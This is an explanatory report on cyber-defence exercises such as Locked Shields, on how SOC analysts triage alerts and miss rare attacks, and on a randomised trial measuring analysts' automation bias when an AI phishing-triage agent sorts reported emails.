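# Human Trainees and AI Defenders in Cyber-Defence Exercises: Monitoring Interfaces, Oversight and Mixed Training

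## What happens in a cyber-defence exercise, and where does AI come in?

A cyber-defence exercise is a training event in which some people protect a simulated computer network while others attack it. The network runs on a cyber range, an isolated set of machines where a wiped disk or a crashed power-grid controller harms nobody. The defenders form one or more blue teams, the attackers form the red team, and the organisers, who also keep score, form the white team. In The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), Sandra Murphy, a regimental sergeant major in the Irish Defence Forces, gives the usual reason for taking part, which is that her teams would otherwise see such attacks only in a real emergency.

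AI systems now take part as well. Some only sort the warnings that reach the defenders, but at the final of the US student competition in April 2026, one blue team consisted entirely of software.

### Two days in Brno

*Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2017) describes a small exercise held at Masaryk University in Brno in May 2017. Twenty professionals formed five blue teams of four. In the scenario, they were emergency crews sent into five organisations whose networks intruders had already compromised, with railway infrastructure at stake. None of them knew the network. On the first day they had three hours to explore it and work out what each machine did. The attack came on the second day and lasted six hours.

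The university ran a similar exercise, Cyber Czech, in March 2019. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) describes how its network worked. The red team had planted weaknesses in the machines beforehand, and a blue team that found one on the first day could fix it before anyone exploited it. Each blue team had its own copy of the same network, with no route to any other team's copy. To each team, the network looked like a single organisation with the Internet beyond it.

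The attackers followed a script. In the 2017 exercise, they exploited particular weaknesses in a fixed order and could not improvise, which kept the load on the five teams equal. The 2019 attackers could also switch among 28 ranges of Internet addresses, so blocking one address did not stop them. The rules of engagement in *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) bar blue teams from attacking the red team, each other or the exercise's own infrastructure.

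A blue team also cannot just shut the network down, because people are using it. Organisers play employees who need email and applications and ask for help when something stops working. The white team adds further tasks, called injects, such as giving a journalist a statement or sending a coordinator a situation report. A green team of system administrators keeps the range running and will help a blue team that gets stuck, but the blue team receives penalty points for the help.

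In the 2017 exercise, each blue team started with 100,000 points and mostly lost points from there. Software subtracted points while a required service was unreachable, the red team entered penalties for successful attacks, and the white team marked the replies to its injects. A live scoreboard showed the blue teams their points by category, but not why they had lost them. The second day ended with a 15-minute debriefing.

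### Locked Shields 2026

Locked Shields, the yearly exercise of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, uses the same format on a much larger scale. It started in 2010 with four nations and 60 participants, according to SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025). The 2026 edition pitted more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams, against about 8,000 attacks in two days, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The 8,000 probably covers all the teams together, which would mean about 500 attacks per team.

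Every team played a rapid reaction force sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally. The systems under attack included power grids, 5G networks, satellite and battle management systems, and a newly added election system. Familiarisation took far longer than in Brno. It ran from 13 to 21 April, with the attacks on 22 and 23 April, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

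A single blue team at Locked Shields looks after more than 140 physical and virtual machines. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) divides the team's work into four stages. The team hardens its systems before the attacks start, then watches for attacks and stops them, reports what it saw, and restores what broke. Teams also answer questions of international law and handle the press. Automated checks contact the services throughout the exercise, and the team loses points for any that fail to respond (Tammsoo, 2026, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*). A team therefore loses points when a defender shuts down a healthy server by mistake, much as it would if an attacker had done so.

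### One alert, from sensor to response

In an ordinary organisation, the security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. A blue team is in effect a SOC for the two days of the attack phase. Its members see the network through a monitoring interface, the screens that show alerts, logs and the state of the machines. Two kinds of software supply most of this information.

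Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers, such as laptops and servers, records what programs do and raises an alert when the activity looks suspicious. A security information and event management (SIEM) system is a central console that collects logs from many sources. According to TechTarget's *endpoint detection and response (EDR)*, EDR does not monitor the network between the computers, while a SIEM can draw on firewalls and network scans as well as the endpoints. AWS (2026), the cloud provider for more than half of the virtual machines at Locked Shields 2026, reports that blue teams used one Amazon product to detect threats and another to gather security events in one place.

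CyberDefenders' *What Is EDR?* gives an example of an alert. The antivirus program has found nothing, but on one computer Microsoft Word has started PowerShell, a tool for running commands. PowerShell has started another standard Windows program to download a file, and seconds later something has tried to read the memory of the process that holds Windows login credentials. These programs are all normal on an office computer, but the order is suspicious because there is seldom a good reason for a word processor to start a chain of events that leads to an attempt to read login credentials.

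The EDR sensor on the computer records this chain and raises an alert, which also goes to the SIEM. An analyst opens it and begins alert triage, deciding whether the alert points to a real attack or can be closed. If the computer belongs to an accountant, the analyst might search the SIEM for an e-mail attachment that arrived just before Word opened, for other computers that contacted the same download server, and for logins with the accountant's password from unfamiliar places. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, such as a clumsy script from the IT department, they cut the computer off from the network, change the password and look for the intruder elsewhere.

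EDR products can do some of this themselves. Cisco's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* lists isolating compromised endpoints as one of their functions. Another class of software, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), runs prepared sequences of such steps across several systems. Automation is attractive because it is fast, but an automated response to a harmless event still takes a working computer away from somebody. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists the risks of automating among the challenges of these platforms.

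A defender can manage one alert, but it is hard to find among so many log entries. Over the two days of Cyber Czech, Tovarňák and his co-authors collected about 6.1 million Linux log entries and 2.9 million Windows ones, or some 450,000 for each of the twenty defenders. Nobody reads that many, so software has to choose which ones people look at.

### Why most alerts can be false even when the detector is good

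Suppose a network produces 10,000 events, of which 100 belong to attacks. The *base rate*, the share of events that belong to attacks, is then 1%. A detector flags 95% of the attack events and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector's *recall* is the share of real attacks that it flags, here 95%. Its *precision* is the share of flagged events that are real attacks, here 95 out of 590, or 16%. The 495 alerts on harmless events are false positives, and the five attacks without an alert are false negatives. The detector classifies 95% of all events correctly, but about five of every six alerts on the analyst's screen are false. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 84% of the time but would miss every attack the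 detector had caught.

The general formula makes it plain where the problem comes from. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When attacks are rare, the term *f*(1 − *b*) is much larger than the rest. Raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision in the example only from 16% to about 17%, while cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% of harmless events lifts it to 49%. With the original detector, precision falls below 2% if only 10 of the 10,000 events are attacks. A vendor's figure for the share of attacks caught is therefore nearly useless to a SOC without the false-flag rate and the share of events that are attacks.

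False alerts are a problem in exercises too, even though attacks are frequent. Dijk and colleagues recorded traffic at the 2024 rehearsal for Locked Shields and found around a million harmless flows an hour, where a flow is the record of one exchange between two machines. A detector that wrongly flagged one flow in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alerts an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. They also note that Suricata, a widely used detection program, raised many alerts while the red team was inactive.

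### Four jobs for an AI

Sorting alerts is an obvious first use for AI. The AI ranks the queue, groups related alerts, or marks some as probably harmless, and people still investigate and respond. Pihelgas (2026), an engineer who has taken part in Locked Shields with a research team that builds AI defenders, lists triaging large volumes of alerts first among the uses of AI. The list also includes adding context to each finding and identifying the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. Sorting still affects what people investigate, because an analyst may never open an alert that the AI has put at the bottom of the queue. People can also slip into accepting the AI's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

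An AI can also advise a person who is handling a situation by explaining a log entry, summarising an incident or proposing the next step. In December 2025 NATO was developing a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to help commanders decide quickly during complex incidents. tportal's *NATO simulirao kako bi izgledao digitalni kolaps Europe* quotes the alliance's technical director for cyber operations as saying that it had not yet been used, even in exercises.

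An AI that acts as a teammate can make changes on the network itself. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) similarly defines automated blue teaming as an autonomous agent with a set of defensive operations it can use. Dijk and colleagues describe a 2021 design for such a player. Sensors gather network traffic, logs and users' support tickets into a database. An AI component analyses the data, control logic decides whether to act, and actuators carry out the action by changing a firewall rule, restarting a machine or answering a ticket. In the example of the accountant's computer, this process would start with the EDR record and end with disconnecting the network cable, with or without a person in between.

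That last condition separates advising from acting. A model that recommends isolating a computer can go from adviser to teammate when someone changes its permissions, even if its recommendation stays the same. The distinction is less clear in real deployments. Tammsoo's interviews indicate that at least one blue team at Locked Shields 2024 used AI to write replies to support tickets. The AI was advising if a person read each reply before sending it; otherwise it was acting, though in a part of the exercise where mistakes do little harm.

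Finally, an AI can compete as a separate team. The clearest case so far is the 2026 final of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, described in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Ten teams of eight students defended their networks, and an eleventh blue team consisted of up to 32 AI agents from Anthropic, working with little human help. The red team also used AI agents, but as tools for attack, so they fall outside these four defensive roles.

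Locked Shields is moving in the same direction. Its exercise director told SecurityWeek in 2025 that internal research was bringing the organisers closer to "a fully automated Blue Team". USTP's *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) lists a Joint AI Research Team from the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, CCDCOE and the Netherlands Defence Academy among the 16 teams at the March 2026 rehearsal. The team had human members, including Pihelgas in earlier years, so it sits somewhere between a human team that uses AI and a fully automated team. A talk at the Swiss Cyber Storm conference described the project's aim as a system that could either support human defenders or operate alone.

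Cyber Coalition, NATO's other large exercise, drew some 1,800 participants in December 2026. Its planner, Alan Sewell, told The Irish Times that it does not currently use AI. The organisers avoid it because of security and ethical concerns, although the attackers they simulate would presumably not share those concerns.

### What counts as mixed training

In mixed training, human trainees and AI defenders take part in the same exercise, as teammates or as rival teams. An AI defender is software that chooses defensive steps, such as isolating a computer, and either carries them out or proposes them to a person. A chatbot that only explains log entries is not an AI defender, and neither is software that only sorts alerts, since people still choose the defence. An exercise that uses AI only on the red team is not mixed training.

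A trainee with an AI teammate has to decide, under attack and short of time, whether to let it disconnect a server, while a trainee with an AI rival may never interact with it. In an exercise built like Cyber Czech, where every blue team has its own isolated copy of the network, the trainee and the AI rival would share only an attack script and a scoreboard. The trainee could learn from the AI only afterwards, in a debriefing that compared its decisions with the trainee's own.

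## Why do people miss attacks on a monitoring console?

People can fail to stop an attack even after software has detected it. In 2013, attackers used fairly simple malware to steal card data from customers of the US retailer Target. A detection tool that Target had installed months earlier raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore noticed it and alerted the company's SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) suggest in *99% False Positives* that the staff may not have believed the alarm.

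Analysts also miss attacks because their attention fades during a long watch and because people overlook things that rarely appear. Psychologists have measured both effects for decades, but seldom in network defenders.

### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss the blips that marked enemy submarines after about half an hour at the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock test. A pointer moved in small steps around a blank dial and occasionally jumped two steps at once, and observers pressed a button when they saw a double jump. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of the two-hour test.

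Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. It usually begins within 15 minutes, or within eight in very demanding tasks. It can occur even when signals are not especially rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images for those that stayed on screen slightly longer than the others. They detected fewer of these targets as time went on, even though targets made up between 10% and 20% of the images.

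A security console is busier than a clock face, so researchers have built tasks that are more like a console. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three such tasks, all belonging to the US Air Force. In one, 20 military and civilian defenders watched for suspicious network addresses they had memorised and for a traffic graph crossing a red line. Their performance fell over 40-minute trials. In another, participants compared lines of network traffic with a hacker's known habits, but the software coloured the lines by how well they matched, so participants could simply look for red and purple.

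*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2014) is the most informative of the three. Participants watched a scrolling traffic log for attacks, which appeared as new lines repeating the addresses and port numbers of a line already on display. New events arrived either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of them were attacks. By the end, participants were catching roughly 77% of the attacks in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, with 16 events a minute and 5% of them attacks, they caught only 44%, even though an attack still came about every 75 seconds.

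Guidetti and his co-authors were not satisfied with any of the three tasks. By their criteria, performance on a proper vigilance task should change with how conspicuous the signals are, how quickly events arrive and how much a person has to hold in mind. Nobody had tested a cyber task on all of these. The tasks also fitted on one monitor and required little security knowledge, and 40 minutes is very short compared with the 10.5-hour days that an earlier study found among military cyber-defenders. They concluded that the field still lacked a modern, validated task that civilian researchers could use. They attributed this to secretive workplaces, the complexity of the job, consoles that differ between organisations, and technological change that quickly makes tasks out of date.

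The three researchers then built the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023). The task uses three monitors. The left monitor shows sixteen green icons that represent decoy files, and the participant presses a key combination when an icon flickers red, which means somebody has touched the file. The centre monitor shows a queue of alerts, which the participant rates using a memorised list of priorities. The ratings feed bar charts on the right monitor, and when a bar crosses a line, the participant reports the network address linked to it.

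Twenty-five working or trainee analysts, with about six years' experience on average, did the task twice, for an hour each time. In the static version, every setting stayed at its hardest. The dynamic version started easy and became harder as flickers rose from 8 to 16 a minute and became more difficult to see, and participants had to keep more bars in mind. The share of correct responses fell by about 27 percentage points over the hour in the dynamic version and rose by about 13 points in the static version.

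Guidetti and colleagues interpret the drop in scores as evidence that their task measures vigilance. But the dynamic version became harder as it went on, so scores could have fallen even if nobody's attention had wavered. The static version is a better test of the effect of time on watch, and participants improved on it, presumably because they were still learning. The software also recorded a miss when a participant did anything else while an icon was flickering, such as rating an alert on the centre screen, so more flickers meant more misses even for someone who was just doing the work. The study is decent evidence that analysts do worse as a console becomes more demanding, but weak evidence that an hour of watching tires them.

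### Rare attacks

People are also worse at finding things that rarely occur, even when well rested. This is the *prevalence effect*. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested it with email in *Hacking The Human*. Thirty people each worked through 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks (3, 15 or 60 messages), depending on the group. The participants were undergraduates who did not know how many attacks to expect, according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021). To take part, they had to spot at least 80% of the attacks in a set of practice messages.

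Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy roughly followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. But the sample is small. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% result rests on about 30 malicious emails.

Sawyer and Hancock conclude that when an automated filter blocks most attacks, people become worse at spotting the few that get through, because attacks are now rarer. They call this the prevalence paradox. A filter that removed harmless messages instead would make attacks more common in what remained, so the effect of an AI that sorts alerts depends on what it removes from the queue. Attackers can exploit the same weakness through a *prevalence denial* attack, in which they flood the console with harmless alerts so that defenders are less likely to notice the real one.

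### An experiment with false alarms

If rare attacks are hard to spot, a detector that raises many false alarms should make its users miss more of them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested this at the University of North Carolina Wilmington with 52 recruits, mostly students, and analysed the results of 51.

Each participant played a junior analyst and chose whether to escalate each of 50 alarms to a senior analyst. The alarms were for "impossible travel", where the same user logs in from two distant places too quickly to have travelled between them. In one example from *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary home or office connections, are a true alarm. In another, logins from Miami and London within an hour can be harmless if the Miami one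 comes from a mobile phone, because a phone abroad may connect through its home country. Participants had a short guide to such cases, but they received no feedback and did not know how reliable the detector was.

For one group, half the alarms were false. For the other, 86% were.

| Median, with mean in brackets | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
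| Share of attacks escalated | 83% (78%) | 86% (69%) |
| Precision of escalations | 80% (80%) | 33% (42%) |
| Share of all decisions correct | 74% (75%) | 76% (76%) |
| Minutes for the whole task | 13.4 (14.0) | 18.8 (19.3) |

The difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant, but the differences in precision and time were. Layman and Roden conclude that a detector with fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate.

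The precision result does not support that, because it mostly follows from the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section. The 50% group escalated, on average, 78% of the attacks and correctly dismissed about 72% of the false alarms. Someone who judged the other group's queue equally well would escalate five or six of the seven attacks and about twelve of the 43 false alarms. Their precision would be 31%, close to that group's actual median of 33%. The participants who saw more false alarms had lower precision mainly because they had fewer real attacks to find, not because they were noticeably worse at telling attacks from false alarms. The wasted escalations are the same burden on a SOC whatever the cause, but better training would not remove many of them.

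The extra time looks more like a real effect on people, but the way participants were split into groups casts doubt on it. Roden (2019) explains in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, the master's thesis that first reported the experiment, that he put an entire class of 20 students in the 50% group by mistake. Eleven volunteers from outside the two participating classes took much longer than the students, almost 24 minutes on average, and most of them were in the other group. If all eleven had been in that group, its other members would have averaged about 16 minutes, and leaving out the volunteers would have reduced the gap between the groups from five minutes to two.

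Even the finding on missed attacks depends on how a handful of alarms are labelled, because the queue held so few attacks. The thesis counted only two of the second group's 50 alarms as true, a false-alarm rate of 96%. On that count, the second group caught 98% of the attacks and the other group 84%, so more false alarms seemed to make people better at catching attacks. The later paper counted seven alarms as true, and the advantage disappeared. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prevalence effect. Layman and Roden suggest that the effect may become serious only when attacks are much rarer than in their test, as they were in Sawyer and Hancock's 1% group.

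### What analysts mean by a false positive

The phone that connects through Miami sets off a false alarm even though the detector works as designed. Alahmadi and her co-authors found that many of the alerts analysts call false positives are like this. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs in the UK, Bulgaria and India. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst said that 99% of alerts were false alarms and that the team still had to look at them all.

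When the interviewers asked what "false" meant, some analysts separated detector errors from *benign triggers*, which are correct detections of something the organisation has a legitimate reason to do. For example, an alert may correctly report an outdated, vulnerable version of Java, which many companies keep because an old program needs it. An experienced incident responder said that benign triggers made up most of the alarms. Other cases are harder to classify. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because the same words are a database command that attackers use. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

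The distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. In an earlier interview study, Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. Analysts who use the term only for detector errors could hold this view and still spend most of the day closing benign triggers. The distinction also means that a more accurate detector would not necessarily save much work, because to dismiss the Java alert, someone still has to know that the company has accepted the risk. One team investigated a flood of unfamiliar traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

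Analysts also have reasons to escalate too much. Some who work for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on almost anything suspicious, because a missed attack could lead to a fine or make them look incompetent. This protects the first analyst but leaves the next one with more alerts to check, and that analyst may do what the Minneapolis team did. Reeves and Ashenden (2023), in *Understanding decision making in security operations centres*, also cite research suggesting that overloaded analysts use rules of thumb to deal with large batches of alerts.

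More recent figures do not suggest that the load has eased. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who examined 200 alerts a day would see a real attack about once every 50 working days. Some attacks would never reach an analyst, so the 2026 survey counts alerts that nobody decides on separately from wrong decisions. In Alahmadi's survey, the SOCs that received more than 100,000 alerts a day had fewer than 20 analysts. Reading every alert in eight-hour shifts would have left them less than six seconds for each. The students in Wilmington averaged 16 to 21 seconds per alarm, even with a guide to the only kind they had to judge.

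### From students to professionals

Students are a better stand-in for SOC staff than they may seem. Layman and Roden point out that many organisations have their least experienced people look at alerts first. The students' accuracy was also not far from the figures for professionals in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents. *SIR-Bench* reports that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false positives, but it gives only "SOC operational data" as its source, so the comparison is loose.

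Students lack knowledge of the particular network they are monitoring. An experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, which Layman and Roden discuss, found that such knowledge mattered more than general security expertise for making accurate decisions. In Roden's thesis, the two participants with a cybersecurity background had a precision of 77%, against 49% for the novices, but this difference may not be due to expertise. Both were in the group where half the alarms were true, and that whole group averaged 75%.

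Students and professionals also differ in motivation. Roden saw several students rush through the alarms, probably for the course credit. Professionals have more at stake, but they also have colleagues to ask and other work to break up the monitoring. The percentage of attacks that students miss in a laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of the percentage a SOC misses. Comparisons between conditions are more useful. If rarity alone makes students miss a larger share of attacks, it probably affects professionals to some degree, since people also tend to miss rare targets in other kinds of search.

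Short sessions are a bigger limitation than student samples. Even the Australian study, which used real analysts, could not keep them for more than an hour at a time because they had jobs to do. The Wilmington experiment's 15-minute sessions were too short to test the usual account of alert fatigue, in which people stop caring about alarms after months of false ones. The evidence for that account comes mainly from analysts' self-reports. The 2026 survey defines a measure of how far an analyst's accuracy drops over a shift, but its evidence of such a drop comes from analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners.

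Cyber-defence exercises last longer than these experiments, but they contain unusually many attacks, which may help trainees learn what an attack looks like. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues that Layman and Roden describe, one group practised on a set of alarms in which 52% were real, and another on a set in which 12% were. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real alarms, the group that had practised with more attacks caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. It is unclear whether trainees would still recognise an attack after weeks of harmless alerts, since real attacks were about 3,000 times as common in Dutt's test as in the large SOC from the 2026 survey.

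## What changes when an AI sorts the alerts?

Many companies let employees report a suspicious email with a button, and somebody in the SOC then has to read it. Microsoft, which sells software for handling these reports, says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to judge each email and write a short explanation. The agent closes the reports it considers harmless and leaves the rest for an analyst.

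Sorting splits one queue into two piles. If the agent is fairly accurate, most of the emails it flags will be attacks, and attacks will be even rarer among the emails it clears than they were in the original queue. If the prevalence effect applies, analysts should do well on the flagged pile and miss attacks in the cleared one. A randomised trial of the Microsoft agent measured how analysts do on both piles.

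### The Microsoft trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports on 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged whether 25 emails were malicious and could not change an answer once given. The emails came from a set of 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees, of which 11 were real attacks. For each email, the analyst could open a folder with a screenshot, the full text, a list of the links and pictures of the pages they led to. Analysts earned $35 to $85 for completing the task, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct answer was worth four points for an attack and one for a harmless email.

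The experiment randomly assigned analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group received their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the Aware group received the agent's flagged emails first, saw its verdict on every email and could open its explanation. The 59 in the Blind group received their emails sorted in the same way, but nobody told them that an AI had done the sorting.

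The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes to test whether analysts would notice them. He reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached explanations that fit the false verdicts. For example, an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation the agent had written for a harmless one. Each queue contained five attacks and 20 harmless emails, and the agent's verdict was wrong on one of each. The flagged pile therefore held four attacks and one harmless email, and the cleared pile held 19 harmless emails and one attack. The Aware group knew that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched their queues exactly.

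### Where the gain in speed comes from

In the paper's main result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Microsoft's product announcement (Pinkston, 2025, in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*) leaves out "per minute" and gives the result as "6.5X more malicious alerts". That is impossible because the control group caught 79% of the attacks, so even a group that caught every attack would have found only about 1.3 times as many.

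Bono calculated the 6.5-fold gain in speed after the trial by counting only the Aware group's work on flagged emails, as if the agent had already closed the others. In the trial itself, all three groups read all 25 emails, and the Aware group took about 50 minutes against the control group's 57, a difference that could easily be chance. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they must be minutes. Five attacks at 2.8 and 20 harmless emails at 1.8 add up to the 50 listed for the whole queue, and nobody could review 25 folders of evidence in 50 seconds.

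The Blind group had the sorting but not the verdicts, so repeating the calculation for that group separates the two effects. Removing the cleared emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and the verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%. This makes sense, because if only 12% of the emails are attacks and the agent is always right, an analyst has to read about one email in eight.

The gain of 6.5 assumes that the agent is always right, based on just 11 attacks. An agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Bono writes that precision and recall of 80% are close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples. At those rates, the gain falls to 5.0, or to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are attacks. Either would still be a large improvement.

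The paper also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by a score that combines precision and recall. This figure also assumes a perfect agent. If analysts see only flagged emails and all of those are attacks, they cannot raise a false alarm, so their precision is 100% even if they read carelessly.

Bono removed 13 participants who had scored below 40% (three Aware, six Blind and four control). This probably matters little, since they came from all three groups and Bono reports that removing them did not change the overall results. He works for Microsoft, which is a better reason for caution, though the paper does publish the figures that count against the product.

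### The attacks that the agent cleared

Those figures concern the agent's mistakes. The table shows the share of analysts who called each kind of email malicious.

| Email | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack that the agent flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless email that the agent flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Attack that the agent cleared | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless email that the agent cleared | 14% | 35% |

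The two groups differed little on flagged emails. The Aware group accepted the agent's false alarm more often than not, but the control group, which had no verdict from the agent, made the same mistake almost as often. The Aware group also spent about 50% longer on each attack than the control group. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. That is probably right, although each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

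The agent's verdict made a large difference for emails it had cleared. The Aware group missed 46% of the attacks among them (about 26 of 56 people), compared with 17% in the control group (about 9 of 52).

Researchers would expect this from automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of mistake that result from it: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not point out. An attack labelled "not malicious" can produce both at once.

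Effort seems to affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. In Bono's trial, the verdict was on the main screen and the evidence was in a folder, so an analyst could agree with one click, without opening the folder. A "malicious" verdict at least gave the analyst something to look for in the folder.

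Still, the 46% overstates the bias. Even an analyst who relied on the agent exactly as much as its accuracy warranted would miss more of the attacks it had cleared than an analyst working alone. If 95% of "not malicious" verdicts are correct, it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before overruling one. The Aware group seems to have done roughly that, since it also raised far fewer false alarms on the cleared emails. On these emails, *d′*, a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of item apart, comes to about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the Aware group. The groups therefore differed mainly in how readily they called an email malicious, and only a little in how well they could recognise an attack.

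The scoring rewarded this as well. An analyst who accepted every "not malicious" verdict unread would have earned 19 of the 23 points available on the cleared emails. The Aware group averaged about 18.5 and the control group about 15.7. The control group's approach would have scored better only if a missed attack had counted as at least 14 or so false alarms. The trial counted it as four, and many SOCs would presumably put it higher.

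The order of the emails may also have contributed. The control group's five attacks were scattered through the queue, while the Aware group had four attacks in the first five emails and one in the next 20. Even without a verdict, people who have just read a dozen harmless emails may be less ready to notice an attack, as in the experiments on rare targets. The paper does not report the misses of the Blind group, which had the same order but no verdicts. Those misses would show how much of the difference comes from the order.

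Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Bono's participants were professionals paid for accuracy on a routine SOC task, and the effect was still large, but they were judging emails sent to a company they did not work for.

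Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged for themselves whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong one in only 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 46%. Measured the same way, the extra misses in Bono's trial come to only about 1% of all decisions.

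### Should anyone read the cleared emails?

Bono recommends that analysts skip these emails. He argues that analysts usually agree with the agent about them, so reading them takes time and adds little protection. But this argument applies only to analysts who can see the agent's verdict. The control group, which didn't see it, caught 83% of the same attacks, so a SOC could also solve the problem by hiding the verdict.

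Suppose employees report 500 emails, 100 of which are attacks, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, as in the trial. It flags 80 of the attacks and clears the other 20. If the SOC closes the cleared emails without reading them, it misses all 20 attacks. Analysts who read the cleared emails catch about 11 of the attacks if they can see the agent's verdict and about 17 if they can't. The table applies the trial's percentages and times to the whole queue.

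| Way of working | Attacks caught | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agent | 79–82 | 143 | 19 |
| Agent, cleared emails closed unseen | 70 | 11 | 4 |
| Agent, everything read with verdicts shown | 81 | 64 | 17 |
| Agent, verdicts hidden on cleared emails | 87 | 144 | 20 |

(The range in the first row arises because Bono gives the control group's overall recall as 79%, while its results on each kind of email imply 82%.)

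The case for closing emails unseen depends mostly on how much time the SOC has. With only four hours and no agent, its analysts would get through about a fifth of the emails and catch fewer than 20 attacks, whereas with the agent they would catch 70. Bono's advice is clearly right for a SOC that cannot keep up with its queue. A SOC that already reads every report would save 15 hours by following it, but would miss around ten attacks it would otherwise catch.

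With an 80% agent, recall fell from 79% to 70%. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent does not reduce protection. But one of his research questions was whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, and four points is outside the three-point margin he suggested. With just over 50 people in each group, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The adjustment is also hard to follow. The least experienced analysts had a recall eight or nine points higher, and the control group had more of them, but that explains only about one of the five points by which the gap shrank.

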